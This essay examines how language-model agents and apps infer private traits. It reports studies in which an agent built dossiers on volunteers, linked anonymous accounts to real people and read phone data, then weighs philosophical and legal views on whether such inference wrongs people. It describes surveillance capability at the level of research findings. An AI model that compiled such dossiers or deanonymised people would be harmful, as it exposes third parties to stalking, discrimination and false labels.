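The agent found some things the volunteers thought they had hidden. It found that the dates of one volunteer's two relationships overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed the affair. It worked out another volunteer's home address, which that person believed was not anywhere online. It also linked anonymous accounts to their owners. One dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, which is sensitive data about somebody who, as far as anyone knows, never agreed to take part.

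Press reports differ on how the volunteers reacted. According to Antipov, about 80% found at least one fact they had thought would be extremely hard to find. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the same 80% as shocked by at least one finding. Antipov's wording supports a weaker conclusion, because a person can be impressed by a discovery without being upset by it. A more informative figure is the 27% of volunteers, or about 24 people, who thought the information could do serious damage. About 50 of the original volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and their answers could have raised or lowered these percentages.

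These volunteers knew the right answers about themselves, which avoids a weakness of the 2023 Reddit study, where researchers had to guess them. They were probably worse at judging how long an investigation takes, so the 30-hour figure is weaker evidence than the team's direct comparison with professionals.

For that comparison, the researchers hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

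| | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| AI agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| AI agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The paper's headline result is that the agent matched the professionals at about one-eighteenth of the cost, $16 compared with $284. With the larger budget, it still cost about a quarter as much as they did and got many more answers right. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

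Seven people is a small sample, though, and the investigators could not interview anyone or visit places, which they might do in an ordinary case. The study shows that an agent can compete with professionals at desk research, the part of their work that someone could most easily repeat for thousands of people.

Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in the dossiers. This is compatible with a score of 8.2 out of 10, because a long document can be mostly right and still contain several errors. When the researchers checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. If a dossier makes 100 statements and each independently has a 3% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%.

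In one funny error, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused significant harm. A reader who has just confirmed a dozen surprising facts in a dossier may well believe a false claim that follows them.

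### Putting a name to an account

The agent in that study usually started with a name. Deanonymisation often starts with an account and looks for the person behind it, and it works because ordinary facts quickly rule out most people. For example, an anonymous writer might live in a city of 200,000 people. If one resident in 2,000 is a vet, knowing that the writer is a vet leaves 100 candidates. If one vet in 50 is 41, knowing that the writer is also 41 leaves two.

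Researchers have known for decades that a few details can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Another team matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. But those methods needed data already organised in tables, and most people's posts aren't. A skilled reader had to turn posts into usable clues, so pseudonymous accounts mostly stayed safe.

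Lermen and colleagues used language models to read the accounts. Their system summarises what each account reveals, finds similar profiles, compares the most likely matches and gives no answer when its confidence is too low. For ethical reasons, they tested it mainly on accounts whose owners had made their identity public, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. In one test, the system searched Hacker News, a technology forum, for accounts belonging to the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles.

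The paper's best result is 68% recall at 90% precision, meaning that the system correctly links 68% of the people who have a match, and 90% of the answers it gives are right. If an attacker ran it on 1,000 people who each had a second account in the collection, it would link 680 of them correctly and about 76 incorrectly, and give no answer for the other 244. Each wrong answer could attribute someone's posts to a stranger.

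The task gets harder as the number of possible matches grows, but more slowly than one might expect. For the LinkedIn test, the team measured the first two figures below and extrapolated the others:

| Accounts to choose from | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | about 45% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | about 27% |

With 89,000 accounts, a method adapted from the Netflix work reached only 0.1% recall, or about one person in a thousand, at the same precision.

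These tests probably make deanonymisation look easier than it is. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile was not trying to hide, and may have written more freely than someone who was. People who write more are also easier to identify. When the researchers split each Reddit user's film comments into two artificial accounts and tried to match them, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48% for those with ten or more.

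Everyone in the LinkedIn test had an account to find. In real life many people would not, which lowers precision just as a low base rate lowers positive predictive value. Suppose only 1,000 of 10,000 people have a matching account, and the system wrongly names an account for 7.6% of the other 9,000, the same rate of wrong answers as before. That adds 684 false matches to the original 76. Precision falls from 90% to about 47%, although the system is no worse at recognising a true match. An attacker could demand more confidence before accepting an answer, but would then find fewer people. In the LinkedIn test with 89,000 accounts, the system still found 45% of people at 99% precision.

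The team also tried a web-searching agent, which cost between $1 and $4 per profile. Given edited summaries of 338 Hacker News users, it named the right person for 226 and the wrong person for 25. A smaller test used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not be certain, because they had no official list to check against. This test is better evidence of a practical risk than the larger ones, since Anthropic had redacted the interviews to protect the scientists.

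### What a phone gives away

The data on a phone is already in one place, but it has been protected, at least partly, because somebody had to look through the photos and make sense of the calendar. Advertising companies traditionally worked with data that software could sort easily, such as locations, purchases and web addresses. Language models can now interpret photos and calendar entries as well.

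Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app called PRIVA-SEE to imitate what an advertising company might do with that ability. In their study, 465 people installed it on their own phones and chose which permissions to grant. The app could read:

- up to 5,000 contacts
- up to 5,000 calendar events and, on iPhones, reminders
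- the phone's current location, but not its past locations
- ten photos, which the app selected as likely to be revealing

A language model then guessed at sensitive characteristics of the owner and gave a reason for each guess. Participants saw the guesses and answered questions about them, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

Radway and colleagues found that the system could often make accurate and invasive inferences about the owners and people they knew. Contacts can reveal a lot about other people because owners add notes to remind themselves who someone is. An entry like "John Smith, Tinder" records how two people met, but John Smith has not given the app permission to know that.

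Seeing the inferences changed how willing participants said they were to share such data in future. The change was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small, and people do not always act on what they tell researchers. The result still suggests that many participants had not understood what they were agreeing to when they allowed an app to see their photos.

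Permission screens do little to help users. On Android, the request names the data an app wants without explaining why. Apple requires developers to give a reason, but neither Apple nor Google can check what happens once the data reaches the developer's servers. Someone may reasonably let an app see their photos to edit one, without realising that the same photos could suggest an illness.

The researchers believe their results understate the risk, because a real company could analyse more data on more powerful computers. They seem right about what the technology can do. It is harder to know whether the 465 people are typical, because those with the most to hide may have refused some permissions or avoided the study.

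### Could investigators and data brokers always do this?

Some may object that none of this is new. A good private investigator could already find a hidden relationship, and data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, already have files on millions of people. On this view, AI only makes an old problem more visible.

Skilled investigators could already do largely what these systems do. Lermen and colleagues accept that their system relies on clues such an investigator would recognise, and say the main change is in cost. Paleka and colleagues likewise write that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation".

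The cost of an investigation affects who gets investigated. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $50, on average, from each person whose family and address he knows. At the old price of $284 per investigation, he would lose $234 each time, so he would investigate only the rich. At the new price of $16, he would make $34 per person and have a reason to investigate as many people as he could. The lower price puts people at risk if their secrets are worth between $16 and $284, which probably includes most of the population.

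The difference is smaller for someone with a determined enemy, such as a jealous former husband, who might have paid the $284 anyway. Cheaper investigations mainly help pursuers who could not afford a professional investigator or did not want to explain why they needed a woman's new address.

The objection is stronger for data brokers, because they already work on a huge scale. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned Gravy Analytics for collecting and selling location data even when users had not consented, as Radway and colleagues recount. The data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* (Meineck, 2025) reports on commercial datasets with 278 million locations that buyers could use to spy on the EU and NATO. Buyers don't need a language model to infer that someone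 whose phone is at a mosque every Friday is probably Muslim.

Location records, however, are little help with many of the questions in the investigators' test, such as who someone's former partner is. Agents can answer those questions by reading. They can also use brokers' data, as the agent in Paleka's study did, so the two sources of risk add to each other.

Language models may let outsiders infer some of what advertisers know about a person without buying the data. Advertisers use personal data to help decide who sees an ad, so the ads a person sees partly reflect that data. Researchers analysed more than 435,000 Facebook ads seen by 891 Australians and found that models could infer personal traits from the ads alone, according to the research centre ADM+S. Using the models was over 200 times cheaper than human analysis.

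In September 2026, the facial-recognition company Clearview was testing a similar tool that links a face match to possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts, according to Lacsina in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

Low cost also increases the number of mistakes. A client who pays an investigator for 30 hours of work will probably read the report carefully and ask about anything odd, but someone who orders 10,000 dossiers will not. At $100 each, the dossiers would cost $1 million, compared with about $22 million for the same work at the investigators' hourly rate. If each contained 100 statements and 3% were false, there would be 30,000 false claims about people who might never learn that the dossiers exist.

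## Is it wrong to infer what a person has not disclosed?

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether working out someone's secret can wrong them if nothing else happens. The better arguments suggest that a passing guess wrongs nobody, but deliberately searching for a secret and recording it can be wrong even before anyone uses the record.

Two cases about the woman with epilepsy help test the arguments. She wants only her family to know about her condition, but her remarks about driving, bedtimes and strobe lights hint at it.

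- The friend: someone who has heard these remarks in conversation puts them together, concludes that she probably has epilepsy, and tells nobody.
- The firm: a company runs the same guess on the public posts of a million people, including her, and stores the result beside each name.

At the 1% base rate and 90% accuracy of the earlier example, the company would label 108,000 people as epileptic, and 99,000 of them would not have epilepsy.

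Most people would probably excuse the friend and feel uneasy about the firm. A good theory should explain that difference or give a reason to abandon one of the reactions.

### Agreeing to share one fact but not another

The simplest argument against inference is about control:

1. People have a right to decide who learns sensitive facts about them.
2. They give up that right over a fact only by agreeing to share it.
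3. Someone who agrees to share one fact has not agreed to share everything that others can derive from it.
4. So whoever derives a sensitive fact without agreement infringes the person's right.

The claim that people have not agreed to such inferences is easy to defend. Target's customers knew that the shop could see them buying lotion, but they did not know that this might reveal a pregnancy. Solove calls consent "a farce" when a company can infer things beyond what its privacy notice told people. Better notices would help only a little, because people are bad at predicting what others can infer from their writing.

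The claim that people have a right to decide who learns sensitive facts about them is harder to defend, because nobody can control everything that others conclude. A man who comes to work pale and shaking can't forbid his colleagues to think he is ill.

*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) adopts a more modest version from the philosopher Andrei Marmor. He argues that people have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves, including showing different sides of themselves to different people. Nobody can have complete control over this or should have too much. Marmor admits that "reasonable" is vague. His version avoids the absurd result about the colleagues, but it doesn't settle whether the woman kept any claim over her diagnosis after she talked about strobe lights.

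### Can people give up a right by accident?

Rumbold and Wilson try to answer this question, starting from a real case. In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. When a Twitter user signed up, the app scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed and alerted them if someone seemed to be in distress, without telling the people it scanned. The charity said that all the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Within a couple of days people started a petition accusing the charity of breaching people's privacy, and the app shut down permanently nine days after its launch.

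The charity's position resembles that of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote an influential article on the right to privacy in 1975. Suppose someone absent-mindedly leaves a private picture where a visitor would have to go to some trouble to avoid seeing it. Thomson thinks the owner has waived the right that others not look at it. Rumbold and Wilson point out that the same reasoning seems to cover anything the visitor can infer from the picture. They reject this conclusion with an argument of their own:

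1. A person can waive a right only intentionally.
2. Someone who doesn't realise that a published fact reveals a second one does not intend to publish the second.
3. So publishing the first fact does not waive the right over the second.
4. A right that someone has not waived still binds other people, even if the information is now in public view.
5. So inferring the second fact can infringe the person's right to privacy.

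They compare this to leaving the keys in a car, which is careless but doesn't give anyone permission to drive it away. They also accept that carelessness can make some duties impossible to fulfil. If the neighbours have a loud, very personal argument with the windows open, the person next door can't help hearing that they are arguing, but can still avoid listening closely or repeating what they said.

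Their main example is Annabel, a famous actress who donates her DNA to science and agrees to post it online under her name. She doesn't know that a geneticist could use it to diagnose her rare disorder, which she wants to keep private. A researcher called Brian makes the diagnosis and tells the newspapers. Annabel certainly seems to have a complaint against him.

Telling the newspapers might be the only thing Brian does that wrongs Annabel, though. Rumbold and Wilson therefore consider a second version, in which Sherlock Holmes meets her at a party and deduces the disorder from her stories. They accept that Holmes infringes her right just by trying to work it out.

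This sounds extreme, since people draw conclusions about each other all day. Rumbold and Wilson limit the claim in several ways:

- People often can't help drawing a conclusion. Someone who tastes a friend's coq au vin may realise at once that he did not spend the summer training as a chef, as he claimed.
- The right covers facts about a person's life and not judgements of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest.
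- Infringing a right can be justified. A man who works out that his sister has lost her job may tell the family so that they can support her.
- The duty applies only when someone has reason to think that the information was private and that the person would want to keep it so.

They use the last limit to distinguish two kinds of research on tweets. Detecting flu is probably acceptable, because flu carries no stigma and the users are already tweeting about their symptoms. Detecting suicidal thoughts is not, because most people would treat those as private.

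Privacy norms differ between groups, however. An Orthodox Jewish woman might regard a photograph of herself with her hair down as very private, but a neighbour in an English village might not know this. Rumbold and Wilson reply that people should consider how likely someone is to belong to a minority with different norms. That is a lot to ask of a neighbour, but much less to ask of a firm that holds data on a million people, since some of them will almost certainly belong to such minorities.

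### The case that reasoning wrongs nobody

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. He argues that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He calls this the Inference Principle.

In his main example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Tom knows that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work properly, so he concludes that Smith's kidneys don't. Smith did not know that dialysis revealed this and did not want Tom to know it. Mainz thinks it plausible that Tom has done nothing wrong, and argues as follows:

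1. Tom obtained both pieces of information legitimately, one from Smith and the other from a medical textbook.
2. Drawing a conclusion from them is also legitimate.
3. If someone starts from a legitimate position and takes only legitimate steps, the result is legitimate.
4. So Tom does not violate Smith's right to privacy by reaching his conclusion.

The idea about legitimate steps comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of property is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

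One could object that Mainz assumes what he needs to prove when he calls the inference legitimate. Rumbold and Wilson would say that the inference itself is wrong if Tom knows that Smith wants to keep the condition private.

Mainz has two good replies. First, if Holmes wrongs Annabel by deducing her illness, then people can violate rights merely by thinking, which many philosophers reject. Second, the rival view would create strange duties. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and that he won't be able to help guessing his new neighbour's politics once he hears about the man's car. If the neighbour wants to keep his politics private, Tim apparently ought to cover his ears when the neighbour starts boasting about his truck.

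Mainz also questions the claim that nobody can waive a right by accident. Some philosophers regard consent as an act of communication, and on their view a person can give it through words or conduct without meaning to. He adds that many people now know that companies make inferences from what users share online. But a person can know this without knowing that a remark about strobe lights could reveal epilepsy.

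These replies defend the friend's inference better than the firm's, because the firm does more than think. It has to collect posts, pay for computing and keep a database. Mainz anticipates part of this objection with a case in which a computer makes the guess about the truck owner, and he still sees no violation. But his example involves one neighbour and one fairly mild secret, and people's intuitions about it may not apply to a list of 108,000 supposed epileptics.

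The Inference Principle also has limits. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct, but 11 of every 12 people on the firm's list are healthy. He doubts that a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy. Even if he is right, the healthy people may have another complaint, such as unfair treatment.

The principle also covers only information that someone obtained legitimately. Mainz accepts that it might not apply if Tom had asked Smith about the dialysis to trick him into revealing his condition. He also concedes that companies illegitimately obtained much of the personal information they use. A firm that relies on his principle would therefore have to defend how it got the posts.

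### When other people's data gives someone away

The arguments so far concern what a person shared herself. But the firm also needs to know that avoiding strobe lights and driving is linked to epilepsy, which its model learned from other people's writing.

Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, describes such a system with a simple formula:

P<sub>W</sub>: D<sub>i</sub> → A<sub>i</sub>

Here P is a model trained on W, the data about many other people. D<sub>i</sub> is the information available about a particular person i, such as her posts, and A<sub>i</sub> is the model's prediction about her, such as that she has epilepsy. Even if she chooses carefully what goes into D<sub>i</sub>, she has no say over W.

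This leads Mühlhoff to treat privacy as a collective matter. On his definition, someone violates the predictive privacy of a person or group if all of these are true:

- They predict sensitive information about that person or group.
- They do so against the will of those concerned or without their knowledge.
- They base the prediction on data about many other people.
- The prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.

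The definition covers inaccurate predictions, so it also protects the 99,000 healthy people on the firm's list. This is an advantage over theories that limit privacy to true secrets.

Mühlhoff also describes a "prediction gap" between knowing something about a population and claiming it about an individual. The firm can use its model to estimate that about 8% of people who write like this have epilepsy. If it then treats one of them as epileptic, it is treating a possibility as a fact, and that person bears much of the harm if the firm is wrong.

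Mainz objects that people make inferences about third parties all the time. Suppose Facebook guesses the politics of someone who has no account from what her friends have said about their own. An acquaintance who knows the same friends could make the same guess, and hardly anyone would say the acquaintance had violated her rights. Mainz thinks that if Facebook has done something wrong, it may be in how it uses the guess, for example to manipulate voters.

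Mühlhoff's 2021 definition largely avoids this objection because it requires a decision that affects someone. The acquaintance who guesses and does nothing makes no such decision. Mühlhoff deliberately leaves open whether a prediction without consequences could also be a violation.

Mühlhoff's later definition is harder to defend against Mainz. The abstract of *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) drops the condition about decisions, although it requires that the prediction be made against the person's will and without her knowledge. A friend's silent guess might then count, since the friend also learned about epilepsy from other people. But the article is mainly about "prediction power", the advantage that platform companies have over the rest of society because they can make such predictions. This may explain why a firm's prediction is worrying even before the firm acts on it, while a friend's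 is not.

One person's data can expose another, as when an identical twin publishes her genome and also reveals most of her sister's. Requiring people to get others' permission before talking about themselves would be far too broad if it applied to everyone whose writing helps a model learn, because people with epilepsy could then hardly discuss their seizures online. Mühlhoff sensibly attributes the violation to the predictive system as a whole, and describes the people who supplied the data as involuntary donors.

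### The setting in which people share information

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply the theory to language models. They list five features of a flow of information, and changing any of them can change what people may reasonably expect:

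| Feature | When the woman sees her doctor |
|---|---|
| Data subject | The woman |
| Sender | The woman |
| Recipient | Her neurologist |
| Information type | Her seizures |
| Transmission principle (the terms of sharing) | Medical confidentiality |

The sender, the recipient and the terms all change if the neurologist passes the information to the patient's employer. It has then gone where it should not, although it was never completely secret.

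Applying the theory to inference requires arguing that an inference creates a new flow of information. The woman told other music fans about a concert, and the firm turns this into information about her health for itself and perhaps its customers, on terms that nobody agreed to. So the firm can break the norms of the setting even if every post was public. Brown and colleagues write that publicly available text was not necessarily intended for the public. They argue that a model that truly preserves privacy would never reveal a user's data, or let others infer it, outside the context the user expected.

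They also show why one person's consent is not enough. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave Bob's message to Charlie. It would also leave Bob's question to Alice about custody of her children, which reveals the divorce without using the word.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This would help prevent leaks of memorised data but probably wouldn't do much to prevent inference, because a model could learn the connection between strobe lights and seizures from a medical textbook.

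The main objection to contextual integrity is that new practices may not have settled norms yet, and existing norms may be bad. If firms profile people for long enough, everyone may come to expect it, and profiling would then seem acceptable under the theory. Its defenders can reply that a norm should also serve the purpose of the setting. People join a patients' forum to get help, so a practice that makes them afraid to describe their symptoms defeats the forum's purpose, however common the practice becomes. This is a good reply, but it means that a survey of people's expectations can't by itself settle whether a practice is acceptable.

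### How ChatGPT users judged inferences about themselves

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about those expectations from a study of 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Each user uploaded an exported chat history to a tool that extracted facts from the messages and then inferred things the user had not stated. The tool sorted these inferences into six categories, including relationships, interests and goals.

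The participants explored the results for about 15 minutes and chose one inference that stood out to them from each category. The tool then added the remaining inference it rated most sensitive in each category. This gave 12 inferences per person and, with one missing, 215 in total. The participants rated each inference on five-point scales, then gave interviews and sketched who should have access to what.

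The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was 3.97 out of 5, although 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but not surprising. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

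Participants could be uncomfortable with an inference because it was wrong or because it was right. They gave 22 of the 215 inferences low scores for both accuracy and comfort. Another 15 were accurate but made participants uncomfortable, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. Participants also objected when the tool treated a task as a fact about them, for example when it inferred an interest in acting from brainstorming for a course.

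Who would use the inference made a large difference:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort, all inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves its conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

This fits contextual integrity well, because the same inference became less acceptable when it went to someone else. But the study can't show whether the recipient or the purpose mattered more, since each recipient came with a different purpose. The finding also supports the claim that agreeing to share something with one company doesn't mean agreeing to every later use. One participant said he had knowingly accepted a loss of privacy in return for help with emails, and several others said they would put up with some discomfort if an inference was useful enough.

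The results are weaker evidence about how common such reactions are, because the sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and it excluded people who would never upload their chat history to a research tool. That tool also produced the inferences, and nobody knows whether ChatGPT itself would make or keep the same ones.

A larger survey would fix some of these problems, but it could not show that an inference is morally acceptable. People can be comfortable with something that harms them, especially if they don't know about the harm, or dislike something that wrongs nobody. An average rating can also hide a minority's serious complaint. And when users rated inferences about their relationships, nobody asked the partners, relatives and friends whom those inferences also described.

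### Asking the firm to justify itself

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that depends less on what people expected when they shared their data. They start from people's interest in their identity, their reputation and how others see them. Companies now draw conclusions that affect all three, and the people concerned often can't predict, understand or disprove them, while the companies know what data and methods they are using. They argue that a company should therefore have to justify risky inferences before making them, and that people should be able to challenge them afterwards.

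Before using such inferences on a large scale, the company would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The firm with the epilepsy list would have trouble meeting the last requirement, because most of its labels are wrong. With a perfect model, it would meet that requirement but could still fail the others. It would have to explain what the list is for and why it is acceptable to use remarks about concerts to find out who is ill.

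The right covers only "high-risk" inferences, and Wachter and Mittelstadt do not define these consistently. In their introduction, an inference qualifies if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and someone uses it for an important decision. A later passage joins the two conditions with "and". Under the first, broader definition, the firm would have to justify its list immediately. Under the second, it could perhaps keep the list without explanation until it used the labels for an important decision, such as whom to insure. The broader definition seems better suited to a right that requires justification in advance.

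One might object that this only moves the problem, because people will disagree about what is "acceptable" and a company will judge its own purposes generously. Wachter and Mittelstadt can reply that people need some standard before they can challenge a company's inferences. Their proposal would at least produce a written justification that others could dispute. They accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, so some companies might still reveal very little.

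Mainz says privacy law probably should not cover inferences from legitimately obtained information. But one could support a right to reasonable inferences without assuming that every inference violates privacy, on the grounds that companies have a great deal of power over people who can't see or correct what those companies infer about them.

### Judging the use instead of the data

Solove also thinks that the law should pay less attention to types of data, and in earlier work he proposed regulating data according to how organisations use it and the harm or risk that results. Because so much ordinary data can reveal sensitive traits, the way data is used is a better guide to harm than its type. For example, a shop can use its sales records for unscented lotion to reorder stock without harming anyone, but an employer could buy the same records to identify pregnant women and avoid hiring them.

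Like Mainz, Solove tends to find the wrong in how people use an inference. But Mainz asks whether an inference violates a moral right, while Solove asks what the law should regulate. Someone could agree with Solove about the law and still think that Holmes wronged Annabel.

A rule about use may come too late. Once the firm has its list, someone can steal it, a court can demand it, or a new owner can use it for another purpose. Solove's emphasis on risk is useful here because storing the list creates a risk even if the firm never uses it.

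Wrongs that do no harm are a more difficult problem. A man who secretly watches his neighbour undress wrongs her even if she never finds out and he never tells anyone. A supporter of Solove's approach could count the intrusion itself as a harm, but would then have to say which inferences are intrusions, which was the original question.

### The friend and the firm

The theories give quite different answers about the friend, but most of them find at least a possible problem with the firm.

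| View | The friend who tells nobody | The firm that labels a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable control | Probably no wrong | Wrong, because people lose control over who can learn about their health |
| Rumbold and Wilson | Infringes her right if he makes an effort to find out | Infringes the rights of people it has reason to think want privacy |
| Mainz | No violation | No violation if it obtained the data legitimately and the inference is correct |
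| Mühlhoff, 2021 definition | Left open | A violation once decisions follow |
| Contextual integrity | No wrong, because he passes nothing on | Wrong if it breaks the norms under which people posted |
| Wachter and Mittelstadt | Not covered | Must justify the inferences first, if they are high-risk |
| Solove | No harmful use | Depends on the use and the risk |

The friend has a strong defence if the thought simply occurred to him. Brown and colleagues observe that people respect each other's privacy by judging when to pass a secret on, not by forgetting it, and the friend has done this. His defence would be weaker if he had gone home and read ten years of her posts to confirm his suspicion, because he would have been prying, even though his belief would be the same. This distinction keeps the most plausible parts of Mainz's view and of Rumbold and Wilson's, because it allows people to think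 freely without allowing them to investigate whatever they like.

The firm went looking for people with epilepsy, so it can't say that the thought simply occurred to it. It also recorded their names, so other people could later find them, and it put 99,000 healthy people on the same list without giving them a chance to object. These facts matter more than the number of people. A million friends who each had one passing thought about somebody's health would not together have done what the firm did.

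Changing the cases supports this explanation. If the firm only estimated how many people in a city have epilepsy and kept no names, most of the objections would no longer apply, although Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether such anonymous totals can infringe anyone's rights. If the friend kept a notebook of the illnesses he suspected in everyone he knew, those people would have good reason to be angry when they found it, even if he had never shown it to anyone.

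## Who is harmed by inferred traits, and how?

People have lost a job, been unable to buy a car or become afraid to speak in public after others inferred something about them, rightly or wrongly. But the best-documented cases involve location data, name matching and human informants, and none shows that a language model's inference harmed a particular person. The evidence about language models is mostly tests on volunteers, allegations in lawsuits and warnings from regulators.

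### Seven kinds of harm

Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, sort the injuries that privacy violations cause into seven types. The two legal scholars were responding to American judges who dismiss privacy lawsuits because they see no harm in what happened. The woman with epilepsy could suffer any of the seven if someone inferred her condition:

| Type of harm | What it covers | Example |
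|---|---|---|
| Physical | Injury or death | A violent former partner works out which clinic she attends and waits there |
| Economic | Loss of money or value | An insurer charges her more |
| Reputational | Damage to her standing | A client hears the rumour and goes elsewhere |
| Psychological | Distress or disturbance | She lies awake wondering who knows |
| Autonomy | Interference with her choices | She stops posting about her life |
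| Discrimination | Unequal treatment that deepens a group's disadvantage | An employer rejects everyone it suspects of having epilepsy |
| Relationship | Loss of confidentiality and trust | She stops confiding in a friend |

Autonomy harms include manipulation and "chilling effects", which is the legal term for discouraging people from lawful activities such as speaking or protesting.

Most of these harms require several steps. Someone has to infer a trait, correctly or not, attach it to a person's name and pass it to someone who can hurt that person, and the recipient has to act on it. Most guesses probably never get that far. Distress and self-censorship can start much earlier, because the person only has to believe that someone might be drawing conclusions about them.

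The typology draws heavily on court cases, so it may miss injuries that people don't sue over. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) adapts it to incidents reported by technology users. Some users described harms the typology did not cover, such as a loss of psychological safety.

### Exposure to employers and strangers

In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available phone data to expose a senior official of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. The site linked one phone to him through the places where he lived and worked. It then reported that the phone's data showed regular use of Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and visits to gay bars. He resigned just before the article appeared.

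The case combines deanonymisation with attribute inference, and no language model was involved. A model might attempt something similar with a person's writing, although the evidence that models can infer sexual orientation from text is weak. Even a wrong guess can cause harm, because a family that believes it may throw out a teenager for being gay.

People can be killed when their personal information reaches a stranger. Citron and Solove describe how Liam Youens bought information about Amy Boyer from the data broker Docusearch, including her work address, which the broker got by hiring someone to phone her and trick her into revealing it. Youens went there and killed her. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that brokers and investigators must take reasonable care when they sell information about someone, because stalkers are known to use their services.

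Docusearch got the address by lying over the phone, which takes time and someone willing to do it. The AI agent that wrote dossiers on volunteers worked out one person's home address without calling anyone. A stalker could use the same capability, but this volunteer had agreed to the search and was not attacked.

### False labels

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report suggested that he might be on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. His wife had to buy the car. Ramirez was not on the list, but the credit bureau TransUnion had compared only his first and last names with those on the list, according to the US Supreme Court's later opinion.

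Name matching is about the crudest inference possible, and it needs no language model. But the false match had the same effect as a correct inference, because the salesman had no way to tell that it was wrong. Ramirez also had no reason to expect the problem. People with epilepsy may think carefully about who could find out, but people without it are unlikely to check whether a database lists them as epileptic. The victim of a false label can at least try to correct it, but only after discovering that it exists.

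Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert on their files. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them had suffered a concrete injury from the alert, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 also had a false terrorist alert on file, but the court did not count this as an injury because nobody outside the company had seen it. Citron and Solove compare this reasoning to claiming that cancer does no harm until it spreads.

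In a 2004 case, a man's credit report wrongly recorded a bankruptcy, and the court found no damages because he had not yet applied for credit. To prove his injury, he would have had to request a loan that he expected the lender to refuse. The court had a reasonable point, since a label that nobody ever reads does its subject very little harm, but the subject can't know whether anyone will read it.

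Errors can also lead to further errors. Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a website that sells profiles of people, because its profile of him wrongly stated that he was married and had professional degrees. Robins was looking for work and argued that these mistakes made him seem overqualified. In its 2016 decision on his case, the Supreme Court remarked that a wrong postcode could hardly do concrete harm. Citron and Solove call this a poor example, because people infer race, religion and income from postcodes. An appeals court let Robins's claim go ahead in 2017, noting that employers and lenders rely on such reports.

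When a trait is rare, most of the people a model labels with it may not have it. In a careless screening program, these wrongly labelled people could easily outnumber everyone else who is harmed.

### Debts and grocery prices

Regulators have found companies using personal data in ways that could lead to discrimination, but have said less about who has suffered from it. On 29 October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned about AI in debt collection after examining a sample of agencies, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). The agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for more about the debtor, including bank details and social media activity.

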